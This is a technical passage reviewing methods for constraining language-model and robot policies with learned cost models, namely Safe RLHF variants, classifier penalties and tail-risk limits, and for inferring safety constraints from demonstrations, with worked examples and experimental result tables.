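*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's anchor is too weak because comparisons can outweigh the labels. Annotators comparing two harmless responses must still name one as more harmful, which raises that response's score. A prompt with K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels.

Its example has five responses, so ten comparisons and five labels. The safest response has a score fixed at −0.9. Another response is also labelled safe, but annotators consistently rank it as the more harmful of the two. Its score c settles where the upward push of the comparisons equals the downward push of the labels:

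10 × [1 − σ(c + 0.9)] = 5 × σ(c).

At c = 0.1 the left side is 2.69 and the right side is 2.62, so c ends up slightly above 0.1. The model then classifies a response as unsafe even though it was labelled safe.

This conclusion fails if the safest response's score can change too. That response loses every comparison and is labeled "safe", so the comparisons and the label both push its score down. Once it has fallen far enough, the comparisons no longer push the other response's score up much, and that response's own "safe" label pulls it below zero. Scores of −10 and −5 fit all the data almost perfectly. With a penalty of 0.01 on squared scores, the scores settle at about −4.9 and −1.9. The penalty would have to be more than thirty times as strong to bring the second score up to zero.

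The example also counts labels differently from Safe RLHF, whose loss includes both responses' labels every time it includes a comparison. Under that loss, five responses produce ten comparisons and twenty label terms, and c settles at −0.45 even if the other score stays at −0.9. More generally, once a safe response's score reaches zero, each label term pushes it down with a force of at least one half, while each comparison with a lower-scoring response pushes it up with a force of at most one half. The highest score among safe responses therefore cannot stay above zero, as long as annotators never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one.

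Real annotators make mistakes, and a neural network cannot set each score separately, so safe responses can still be scored as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that, on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data, Safe RLHF's cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also called 422 of the 466 safe ones unsafe. That is an accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues measured between 85% and 96% on their own test data. The gap suggests that the two teams used different versions of the model or applied its zero threshold differently. If the 58% figure is right, the errors are false alarms, which would make a policy too cautious.

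### A classifier and a one-sided penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the comparisons with an ordinary classifier, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The researchers trained it on 2,500 prompt-response pairs labelled safe or unsafe. They counted any content that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. The classifier's score is the estimated probability that a response is unsafe. When they retrained it on Safe RLHF's data and tested it on the same 1,000 examples, it correctly classified 444 of the 466 safe responses and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones.

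If the score is an accurate probability that a response is unsafe, limiting the average score to 0.05 means that at most 5% of responses are unsafe. But the score no longer measures severity, since a clear insult and instructions for building a bomb both score close to 1.

The paper lists limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which an average of probabilities can't satisfy because it can't be negative. Safe RLHF writes its limit with the opposite sign, so the intended limits are probably 0.4 and 0.5. Even those would allow 40% or 50% of responses to be unsafe, so satisfying them is a weak guarantee of safety.

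The method, called CS-RLHF, also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a penalty that applies only above the limit:

reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit), with λ fixed.

Penalising only the excess over the limit avoids a weakness of ordinary fixed penalties. In the earlier example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, no fixed weight on sin x gave the right answer, x ≈ 0.52. Any fixed weight above 1.73 on the excess over 0.5 does give it, so the developer only needs to choose a large enough weight.

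The paper proves that if rewards never exceed R in size and λ is at least R/ε, the policy that maximises the penalised score has at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the maximiser must score at least that policy's reward. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would score below R − λε, which is at most 0, so it could not be the maximiser.

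The last step works only if the best policy within the limit scores at least 0, which isn't guaranteed because the theorem allows negative rewards. For example, with R = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, a response with reward 1 that exceeds the limit by 0.15 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A response exactly at the limit with reward −1 scores −1, so maximising the score selects the first response, which exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the required weight to 2R/ε fixes the proof.

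The guarantee is weak at the training weight of 20. If rewards ranged from −5 to 5, the repaired theorem would allow the learned cost to exceed its limit by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum, and it bounds only the learned cost, so the certificate in the method's name does not cover true harm.

The measured results are stronger than the theorem. The researchers trained policies with every combination of cost model and training objective, then tested them on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Human judges rated the responses as follows.

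| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | One-sided penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifier | One-sided penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the classifier's data included prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench, so the test favours it somewhat. When the researchers varied the weight between 3 and 10 during training, many jailbreak responses stayed unsafe. At 30, every response counted as safe, but many became much less helpful.

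Dai and colleagues tried a classifier's raw score as the cost in 2023 and found it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model. They thought that rankings give training a direction and labels mark where it should stop. The two findings conflict, but the teams used different data, models and penalties, so neither finding settles whether comparisons are worth keeping.

### What an average limit allows

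Meeting a limit on the average cost guarantees little about rare harm, even if the cost is well anchored. Suppose 95% of policy P's responses have a cost of −5 and the other 5% have a cost of 10, while every response from policy Q has a cost of −1. P's average cost is 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 10 = −4.25. Different kinds of limit treat the two policies as follows.

| What the limit requires | Policy P | Policy Q |
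|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −4.25, passes | −1, passes |
| Every response at most 0 | highest is 10, fails | highest is −1, passes |
| At most 1% of responses above 0 | 5%, fails | 0%, passes |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 0 | 2.5, fails | −1, passes |
| 90th percentile at most 0 | −5, passes | −1, passes |

Lowering the limit on the average, as Safe RLHF did in its later rounds, makes the problem worse here. With a limit of −3, P still passes but Q fails, even though only P ever does harm.

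If harmless responses score −5 and harmful ones score 10, a limit of 0 on the average score allows up to a third of all responses to be harmful. If training lowers the harmless responses' scores to −10, the limit allows up to half. Annotators would hardly notice that change, since both scores correspond to less than a 1% chance of an "unsafe" label. Making harmless responses more cautious can therefore offset harmful ones in the average. Requiring high confidence that the average is within the limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* does, doesn't prevent this.

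A limit on the harmful fraction closes it, because every response with a cost of zero or less counts as 0 and every other response counts as 1. But a response barely above zero then counts as much as a catastrophic one. The average of the worst 10%, or conditional value at risk, reflects severity but is harder to estimate, since only 100 of 1,000 sampled responses contribute to it. The 90th percentile, or value at risk, doesn't depend on how high the costs above it are, which is why P passes.

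The strictest option is a limit on every response, which Dai and colleagues originally wanted. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) approaches it through the safe and unsafe labels, without a cost model. It subtracts a penalty C from the reward of each unsafe response. In the best policy, this multiplies the probability of each unsafe response, before normalization, by exp(−C/β), where β is again the weight on staying close to the reference policy. With β = 1 and C = 5, that factor is about 0.7%. As C grows without bound, the probability of an unsafe response goes to zero, and under mild assumptions the solution becomes the same as with a limit on every response.

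A very large C makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues change the data instead. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the preference, and if both are unsafe, they drop the pair. They can then train with a moderate C. This avoids the missing-zero problem, but the policy has to generalise from the labelled pairs to unlabelled responses. Dropping pairs also discards information about which of two harmful answers is worse.

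### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces the average with a comparison between the trained policy and the reference policy at every level of cost. It starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which compares the sorted costs of many responses from each policy, the lowest with the lowest, the median with the median, and so on up to the highest. If the trained policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at every position, its costs exceed any threshold no more often than the reference policy's do.

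Few pairs of policies satisfy this condition exactly, so RAD measures how much the trained policy improves on the reference. It subtracts the trained cost from the reference cost at each position, counts negative gaps as zero, and requires the weighted average of the gaps to be at least 10. The weights can be equal, fall entirely on the top tenth to target the average of the worst 10%, or rise gradually towards the costliest responses.

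Because negative gaps count as zero, the constraint can hold even when some responses get much worse. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and the trained policy has a cost of −15 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest. With equal weights, the measured improvement is 0.95 × 15 = 14.25, which exceeds the required 10. It would still be 14.25 if the harmful responses had a cost of 1,000. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by the measured improvement minus any deterioration elsewhere, so meeting the constraint guarantees a reduction of 10 only if nothing gets worse. They write that deterioration typically approaches zero during training, but the constraint does not require this.

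The missing zero also matters here because sorting mixes responses to different prompts, so an offset f(x) can change which responses are in the tail. Suppose the reference policy's costs on two prompts are 0 and 10, and the trained policy's are 5 and 5. The worst cost has fallen from 10 to 5. If we subtract 20 from the costs on the second prompt, the reference policy's costs become 0 and −10 and the trained policy's become 5 and −15, so the worst cost has risen from 0 to 5. The differences within each prompt are the same in both cases, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the tail improved.

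The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. Their own cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. They also used adversarial prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose the less harmful of two responses.

| RAD weighting | Safe under the cost model | Wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
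|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Rising, Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| Rising, power | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The first column of results comes from the model that also supplied the training signal, so it mainly shows that the optimisation worked. On HarmBench, most of the leads over Safe RLHF are within the variation between seeds, and only the lead from power weighting is clearly larger. The variant that targeted the worst 10% had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average learned cost, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred Safe RLHF.

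### When the learned scale hides the worst cases

A tail limit helps only if the cost model gives the worst cases high enough scores. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that Bradley-Terry models fail to do this. They are mainly concerned with robots, where one harm tends to lead to others. A robot that hits one obstacle is often badly placed for the next few seconds and hits several more, so a few runs have very high costs. They say Bradley-Terry models tend to learn a more symmetric cost distribution, which understates the average cost.

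They support this with measurements rather than a proof, but the formula shows how it can happen. A gap of 5 between two scores already predicts the ranking with 99.3% certainty, and widening the gap to 50 barely increases that certainty. Comparisons therefore show that 200 collisions are worse than 10, but not how much worse. If a robot has 10 collisions in 90% of runs and 200 in the rest, its true average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 20 per run. A cost model might score the 10-collision runs −1 and the 200-collision runs 3, which ranks them correctly and puts each on the correct side of zero. The average learned cost is then −0.6, so the robot satisfies the learned constraint.

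Li and colleagues found this pattern in three simulated navigation tasks. They compared their own method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), with a version of Safe RLHF adapted to robots. Both methods had a limit of 0 on the learned cost. The last column gives the true cost of a policy trained directly on the true cost.

| Task | True limit | Safe RLHF version, learned / true cost | PbCRL, learned / true cost | Trained on true cost |
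|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 0.12 / 26.97 | 0.50 / 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 1.62 / 41.85 | −0.73 / 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | −0.51 / 50.78 | −0.12 / 37.51 | 38.25 |

The Safe RLHF version ended close to its learned limit in all three tasks but exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. On Button, its cost model classified 82% of runs correctly, compared with 80% for PbCRL's, yet only PbCRL met the true limit. Accuracy measures how many runs the model puts on the correct side of zero, not how far from zero it should put them. In three simpler tasks that limited a robot's speed, the Safe RLHF version was much closer to the true limit and met it in one, which fits the explanation that cascading collisions cause the problem. RLSF, the method that copies a segment's label onto every step, was too cautious, with a true cost of only 8.20 on Goal.

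PbCRL keeps the safe and unsafe labels as an anchor but adds a "dead zone" of width δ above zero. For a run labelled unsafe, the training loss uses σ(c − δ) instead of σ(c). With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a score of 1 has a fitted probability of 50% instead of 73%, so training keeps pushing its score up. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe run has a higher score at each training step than it would without the dead zone. They call this a heavier tail. The proof covers only the label loss, and it shows that unsafe scores rise, not that the learned distribution has the right shape. For example, raising every unsafe score by 1 would not widen the gap between a run with 10 collisions over the limit and one with 200.

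The measured distributions moved closer to the true ones. On Goal, the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another, fell from 42.7 to 16.8. A width of δ = 0.1 helped only slightly and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious, so the width needs careful tuning. Lowering the limit of the Safe RLHF version also reduced its true cost, but the researchers report a worse trade-off with performance.

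PbCRL therefore adjusts δ during training. It labels a small batch of runs from the current policy and changes δ to bring the share that the cost model classifies as unsafe closer to the share labelled unsafe. Without this step, the cost model was trained only on the 18,000 labels collected beforehand, not the 2,000 from later policies, and the true cost exceeded the limit on both Goal (22.70) and Push (37.48).

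PbCRL also trains the cost model with a term that favors spread-out scores, because the policy learns little from nearly equal ones. Halfway through training on Goal, the policy's true cost was 24.8 without this term and 18.4 with it.

The evidence for chatbots is thin. In a preliminary trial with Llama-3.2-1B, a judge model gave PbCRL a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Their average learned costs were almost the same, at −3.03 and −2.97. A single answer involves no chain of collisions, and the trial did not test whether harm in text has a similarly long tail.

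In the robot tasks, a script that knew the true cost supplied all the labels, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without errors. The adjustment of δ depends on that assumption because it treats the labelled share of unsafe runs as correct. With the error rates from the earlier example, annotators would flag 5.75% of responses when only 1% were harmful, and the adjustment would pull the cost model towards 5.75%.

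## Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from what careful people do, whereas labels and comparisons need somebody to judge harm. The method assumes that the demonstrator pursues a known reward within a constraint that nobody has written down. Places where the demonstrator gives up reward for no visible reason are evidence of that constraint. For example, if the reward is a short journey, a driver who is in a hurry but always slows down outside a school gives evidence of a rule about driving there.

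*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. In a simulator, an agent takes the lower bridge because it is quicker. In the real world, a lion occupies that bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, but the expert's detour suggests that the agent should avoid the lower bridge.

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations suits rules that are easier to follow than to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a motorway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. The work described here deals with vehicles and robots, so a demonstration is a path, meaning a sequence of situations and actions.

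### Scoring a constraint by what it rules out

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a statistical problem. They assume that the demonstrator is good at earning reward but not perfect, so that

probability of a path = exp(reward) × feasibility / Z.

Feasibility is 1 if the path respects the constraint and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all allowed paths, so the probabilities add up to 1. An allowed path with 1 more reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

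The best constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The rewards of the demonstrated paths are fixed, so a constraint can raise their probability only by ruling out other paths, which lowers Z. If it rules out even one demonstration, the probability of the whole set drops to zero. The best constraint therefore rules out as much as possible of what an unconstrained agent would do without ruling out any demonstration.

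Consider a robot that crosses a small grid from the bottom left to the top right, moving only up or right.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | A3 | B3 | Goal |
| Row 2 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| Row 1 | Start | B1 | C1 |

Four of the six paths go through B2, which has a smooth floor and adds 2 to the reward. The other cells add nothing. Without a constraint, the demonstrator would take each path through B2 with a probability of 23.4% and each of the two edge paths with a probability of 3.2%. The demonstrator takes the edge path through B1, C1 and C2, so the four cells it avoids could be off limits.

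| Cell off limits | Share of unconstrained paths ruled out | Probability of the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.2% |
| A3 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| A2 | 50% | 6.3% |
| B3 | 50% | 6.3% |
| B2 | 93.7% | 50% |

Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations, so B2 comes first. The two edge paths then have a probability of 50% each. Adding A2, A3 or B3 would rule out the other edge path and raise the demonstrated one to 100%. A single demonstration is weak evidence for this second constraint, because a free choice between two equally good paths would produce the same result half of the time. With ten demonstrations of the same path, that probability falls to 1 in 1,024. But no number of repetitions would show which of the three cells is forbidden. Adding a constraint that still allows the demonstrations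 also never lowers their probability, so the procedure needs a rule for when to stop.

The formula assumes that actions have predictable results, but if a wheel can slip, for example, the path also depends on chance. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems with random outcomes and also computes the demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

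### Alternating between policy and constraint

Realistic tasks have too many situations to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues replace the yes-or-no feasibility with a neural network that gives each situation and action a score between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores along a path. Their method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn reward under the current scores, and then it changes the scores to make that policy's paths less probable and the demonstrated paths more probable. If every cell in the grid has its own score, the second step is

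change in ln(score) = step size × (demonstrator's average visits − policy's average visits).

With all scores starting at 1 and a step size of 1, the first round gives the following.

| Cell | Demonstrator's visits per run | Policy's visits per run | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 (cannot rise) |
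| C2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 (cannot rise) |
| C1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 (cannot rise) |

Under the new scores, the demonstrated path has a probability of 11%, and the share of runs through B2 has dropped from 94% to 85%. Further rounds continue this shift until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

A2 and B3 also lost much of their scores, mostly because they lie on common routes through B2. More varied demonstrations would prevent this. If half of the demonstrations had taken the other edge path, the demonstrator's visits to A2 and B3 would average 0.5, the same as the policy's, and their scores would stay at 1.

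On the grid, the policy follows directly from the formula. In larger tasks, Anwar and colleagues train the policy by constrained reinforcement learning with an adjustable multiplier, much as Safe RLHF does. Because the network's scores never reach 1, no policy could satisfy a limit of zero, so the researchers set the limit slightly higher. They also add a term that pulls all scores towards 1, which favours explanations with few constraints.

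### What demonstrations cannot settle

A constraint is hard to infer from demonstrations if it rarely changes what the demonstrator does. If A3 were off limits instead of B2, an unconstrained robot would visit A3 in only 3.2% of runs. Ten demonstrations that avoid A3 would then be only 1.4 times as probable with the constraint as without it, and a hundred would be 25 times as probable. A demonstrator who always took the best path would avoid A3 with or without the constraint, so no number of demonstrations would reveal it. Missing the constraint does harm later, if a new task makes A3 worth visiting.

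Behaviour in a single task also doesn't show whether a robot is obeying a constraint or avoiding a large penalty. Multiplying exp(reward) by a feasibility score is the same as adding ln(score) to the reward, so a score of 0.000045 on B2 is equivalent to a penalty of 10. With either one, fewer than one run in a thousand crosses B2. A constraint and a penalty lead to different behaviour only when the reward changes. If B2 became worth 15, a robot with a penalty of 10 would gain 5 by crossing it, while a robot with a real constraint would still go around.

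Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth noted in 2024 that, for certain kinds of constraint, learning from one task reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour and is simpler to implement (as summarised by Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025, in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*). A specialised method for learning constraints may therefore be unnecessary for a hard rule in a fixed task.

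Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that the equivalence fails for limits on averages. If a rule allows B2 in at most 1% of runs, a demonstrator who maximises reward exactly, without the randomness in the formula above, crosses B2 in 1% of runs. A penalty can make that mixture optimal only if it exactly cancels B2's advantage of 2, but then crossing B2 every time, which breaks the rule, is equally good. If B2's advantage is 5 in a second task, the penalty there has to be 5, so the 1% limit explains the demonstrations in both tasks but no single penalty does.

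An error in the assumed reward causes an error in the inferred constraint. If the demonstrator's cart rattles badly on the floor of B2, crossing it may be worth −3 to the demonstrator rather than +2. Then 91% of runs go around the edge even though nothing is off limits, and all ten runs in a set of ten do so 39% of the time. A method that assumes +2 will conclude that B2 is off limits, which is a false alarm. The reverse error leads to missed harm. If B2 is worth +2 and is off limits, but the method assumes −3, ten runs around the edge give it little reason to infer a constraint.

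Leaving the reward partly unspecified avoids assuming the wrong one, but it can make the demonstrations uninformative about the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) tested two models of a demonstrator who was minimising path length around an obstacle. The first had 20 unknown parameters, all restricted so that longer paths were worse, and the method recovered the obstacle completely. The second had only two unknown parameters but allowed for a demonstrator who wanted the longest path possible. That preference could explain the detours without any obstacle, so the method could not certify anything as safe or unsafe.

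### Recovering the point of no return

Even with the right reward and plenty of data, the inferred constraint usually differs from the rule the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri and colleagues show that it marks the set of situations from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set of failures themselves. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube.

A lorry driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall, on a road too narrow for turning, needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop if it can slow by 4 metres per second every second. If failure means hitting the wall, a lorry still at that speed 30 metres away has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failing. A safe driver never gets into that position, so the demonstrations look the same whether the rule is "do not hit the wall" or "do not get too close to the wall to stop in time".

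In their proof, Qadri and colleagues first show that the best policies are the same whether they must avoid failures or the situations that inevitably lead to failure, since no policy can enter such a situation and stay safe. They then consider the first round of the alternation, in which the policy has no constraint and visits every situation with some probability. The learned cost of a situation depends on the ratio of the policy's visits to the demonstrator's, so it is infinite exactly where the demonstrator never goes, which is the whole region of inevitable failure.

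This requires a perfect optimiser and a demonstrator who sometimes visits every situation that is still safe. Collecting demonstrations from many tasks makes the second condition more realistic. In a test with about 200 tasks, a simulated vehicle steered around a circular obstacle. The learned regions resembled the computed regions of inevitable failure, with errors that the researchers attribute to sparse demonstrations. The region was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one. An agile vehicle can turn or stop almost at once, so its region nearly coincides with the obstacle. This may explain why earlier experiments seemed to recover the true constraint.

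The point at which failure becomes inevitable depends on the machine, so a constraint learned from one machine is hard to reuse on another. A car that brakes twice as hard as the lorry can stop within 25 metres, but under the lorry's constraint it must start braking at 50, which is needlessly early. If the car starts at full speed 40 metres from the wall, it violates the constraint immediately, so no policy is feasible under the learned cost, even though the car could easily stop.

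Applying the car's constraint to the lorry carries a different risk. Qadri and colleagues assume that the new policy plans ahead and never enters the marked region, so the lorry would have to brake in time. A simpler monitor that checks only the present situation would classify the lorry as safe at 30 metres because the car could have stopped from there, even though the lorry could not. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the region they share. That region would shrink towards the wall itself as more agile machines were included.

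The larger region is the useful one for some purposes, such as building a safety filter. A safety filter overrides a controller just before its actions become dangerous, so its design depends on where danger becomes unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label simulated situations as safe or unsafe, then trains a filter on those labels. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the filter performed about as well as one trained on true labels. Safe situations that the demonstrators skip can be labelled unsafe, so the filter may intervene more often than necessary.

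### Demonstrators who break the rule

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrators respect the constraint. Scobee and Sastry's method allows no exceptions. If 99 demonstrations go around the edge of the grid and one cuts through B2, a hard constraint on B2 gives that one path a probability of zero. The method must then reject the constraint, however strongly the other 99 support it, and use a weaker one.

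A graded score works better because, in the same example, one slip in a hundred demonstrations barely weakens the evidence against B2. The demonstrations are most probable when 1% of paths go through B2, which corresponds to a score of about 0.0007.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead learn a constraint on average cost, so single runs may exceed the limit. They fix the limit in advance and learn only the cost function, because doubling both would leave the constraint unchanged. Their procedure alternates between finding the best policy under the current cost function and raising the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the limit. If only one policy earns the demonstrators' reward, this provably ends with a policy that behaves as they do. The proof doesn't cover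 the version they ran, which simplifies the second step, but that version still converged in their experiments.

A constraint that assigns a cost of 1 to crossing B2 and limits the average cost per run to 0.01 fits the hundred demonstrations, but it also permits the trained policy to cross B2 in one run out of a hundred. The demonstrator may have crossed by mistake, but the policy can cross wherever it gains the most. If all demonstrators share a bad habit, such as rolling through stop signs, a constraint that fits their behaviour has to allow it. More demonstrations from the same people don't fix this, just as more labels don't help when all the annotators overlook the same harm.

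*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a shortage of demonstrations. The user states a confidence level, say 90%, and the method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It treats feasibility as the share of people who would call a path safe. A neural network estimates a range of plausible values for this share, and the method uses a value near the bottom. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 2 has a mean of 0.83, but 90% confidence requires using 0.69. With ten times the evidence (parameters 100 and 20), the mean is the same but the value rises to 0.79, so more demonstrations loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence.

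The method can also show when there are too few demonstrations. It trains a policy under the strict constraint and checks whether the policy gets enough reward. If not, the user collects more data and tries again. The 90% refers to a distribution that a network has learned, so it is reliable only if that distribution describes the real uncertainty. The method also assumes that the demonstrators are optimal and obey the constraint, so it does not protect against demonstrations that violate it.

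### Trusting only what demonstrations certify

Chou and colleagues take a more conservative approach, considering every constraint that fits the demonstrations rather than only the most probable one. They call a situation safe if all of these constraints allow it, unsafe if all of them forbid it, and undecided otherwise.

Some methods assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. If a driver's top speed was 80 km/h and the rule is known to be a speed limit, speeds up to 80 are safe and higher ones are undecided. If the driver would also have benefited from going slightly faster, the limit must be exactly 80, and higher speeds are unsafe.

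The guarantee holds because the true constraint is always among those that fit the demonstrations, so anything those constraints all agree on must be correct. This is true only if the form of the constraint is known exactly and the demonstrations really are locally optimal. If an obstacle is known to be a rectangular box, for example, a few paths that brush past it can determine the whole box and certify all the space outside it as safe, including places that no demonstration visited. If the obstacle is really L-shaped, some of the space certified as safe may lie inside it.

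People rarely demonstrate optimal paths. Chou and colleagues used five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to teach a robot bartender a constraint with 15 unknown numbers, covering how to hold a drink and keep its distance from the furniture and the customer. When demonstrations are imperfect, as these were, they relax the optimality conditions. This removes the guarantee, but they report that the results still tend to be cautious.

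Lindner and colleagues require only that the demonstrations be safe. They can be far from optimal and can serve different, unknown rewards. Each demonstrator is described by average amounts of certain features. For example, driver A might average 10 close passes and 2 hard brakings per 100 km, while driver B averages 2 close passes and 8 hard brakings. Choosing between their styles at random, with each used half the time, gives averages of 6 and 5. If the true cost is a weighted sum of the two features, the cost of this mixture is the average of the drivers' costs, so it is within any limit that both drivers respect. Every other mixture of the two styles is also within that limit. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations, and the method trains the policy to stay inside it.

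A policy with 2 close passes and 2 hard brakings lies outside the hull, although it looks safer than either driver. The method has no information about whether close passes are bad. A rule requiring at least ten such events in total would also fit both drivers, and this policy would violate it. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, since for any policy outside the hull, some constraint fits the demonstrations but forbids that policy. A developer who knows which features are harmful could certify more policies, but only by adding that knowledge as an assumption.

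The guarantee concerns average costs, so a certified mixture can include runs as bad as the worst demonstrator's. It fails if a demonstrator was over the limit, because mixtures close to that person's style are then certified too. It also fails if the features don't capture the real danger. If that danger is braking hard during a close pass, counting hard braking and close passes separately will miss it. In a finite problem, using the frequency of each combination of situation and action as a feature avoids this, but the hull then covers very little unless demonstrations are plentiful and varied. When the averages are estimated from a limited number of runs, the guarantee allows a small excess over the limit and holds only with high probability.

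### Learning without unsafe data

The alternating algorithm is acceptable only in a simulator, because its early policies break the constraint before the algorithm has learned it. Some later methods learn from a fixed dataset instead, but that dataset includes runs by policies that may break the constraint, so collecting it may have involved violations too.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use safe demonstrations alone. They first fit a model of how the machine moves. From points along a demonstration, they make small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and use the model to predict the resulting path. If a changed path would earn more reward, including the reward expected after it ends, they treat it as an example of a violation, because an optimal demonstrator would have taken it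 if allowed. This inference is exact if the demonstrator is optimal over the whole task, the model is perfect and the estimate of later reward is correct, but the researchers don't expect any of these conditions to hold fully in practice.

The tests compared this method, called CF-KKT, with an earlier one, ICSDICE, in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. ICSDICE received additional data that could include violations. A planner then used each learned map to reach a goal. The table gives the share of time steps the planner spent inside an obstacle with each map. It also includes results with the true map, where the planner sometimes clips corners.

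| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

In five harder simulated tasks with walking and running robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. The improvement is large for a method that uses less data, but the remaining violations are too frequent for dangerous applications. CF-KKT is also still vulnerable to a mistaken reward, because it wrongly treats a changed path that is better only under that reward as an example of harm. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward among the limitations, along with the dependence on a model that may be wrong away from the demonstrations.

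Demonstrations give no evidence of a constraint that never binds, so other researchers choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a method that picks tasks in which the constraint should bind. The method keeps a statistical model of where the boundary might lie and finds an especially uncertain point on that boundary. It then requests a route between a start and a goal on either side of the point, so that the shortest safe path touches the boundary there. It updates the model with the new route and repeats the process.

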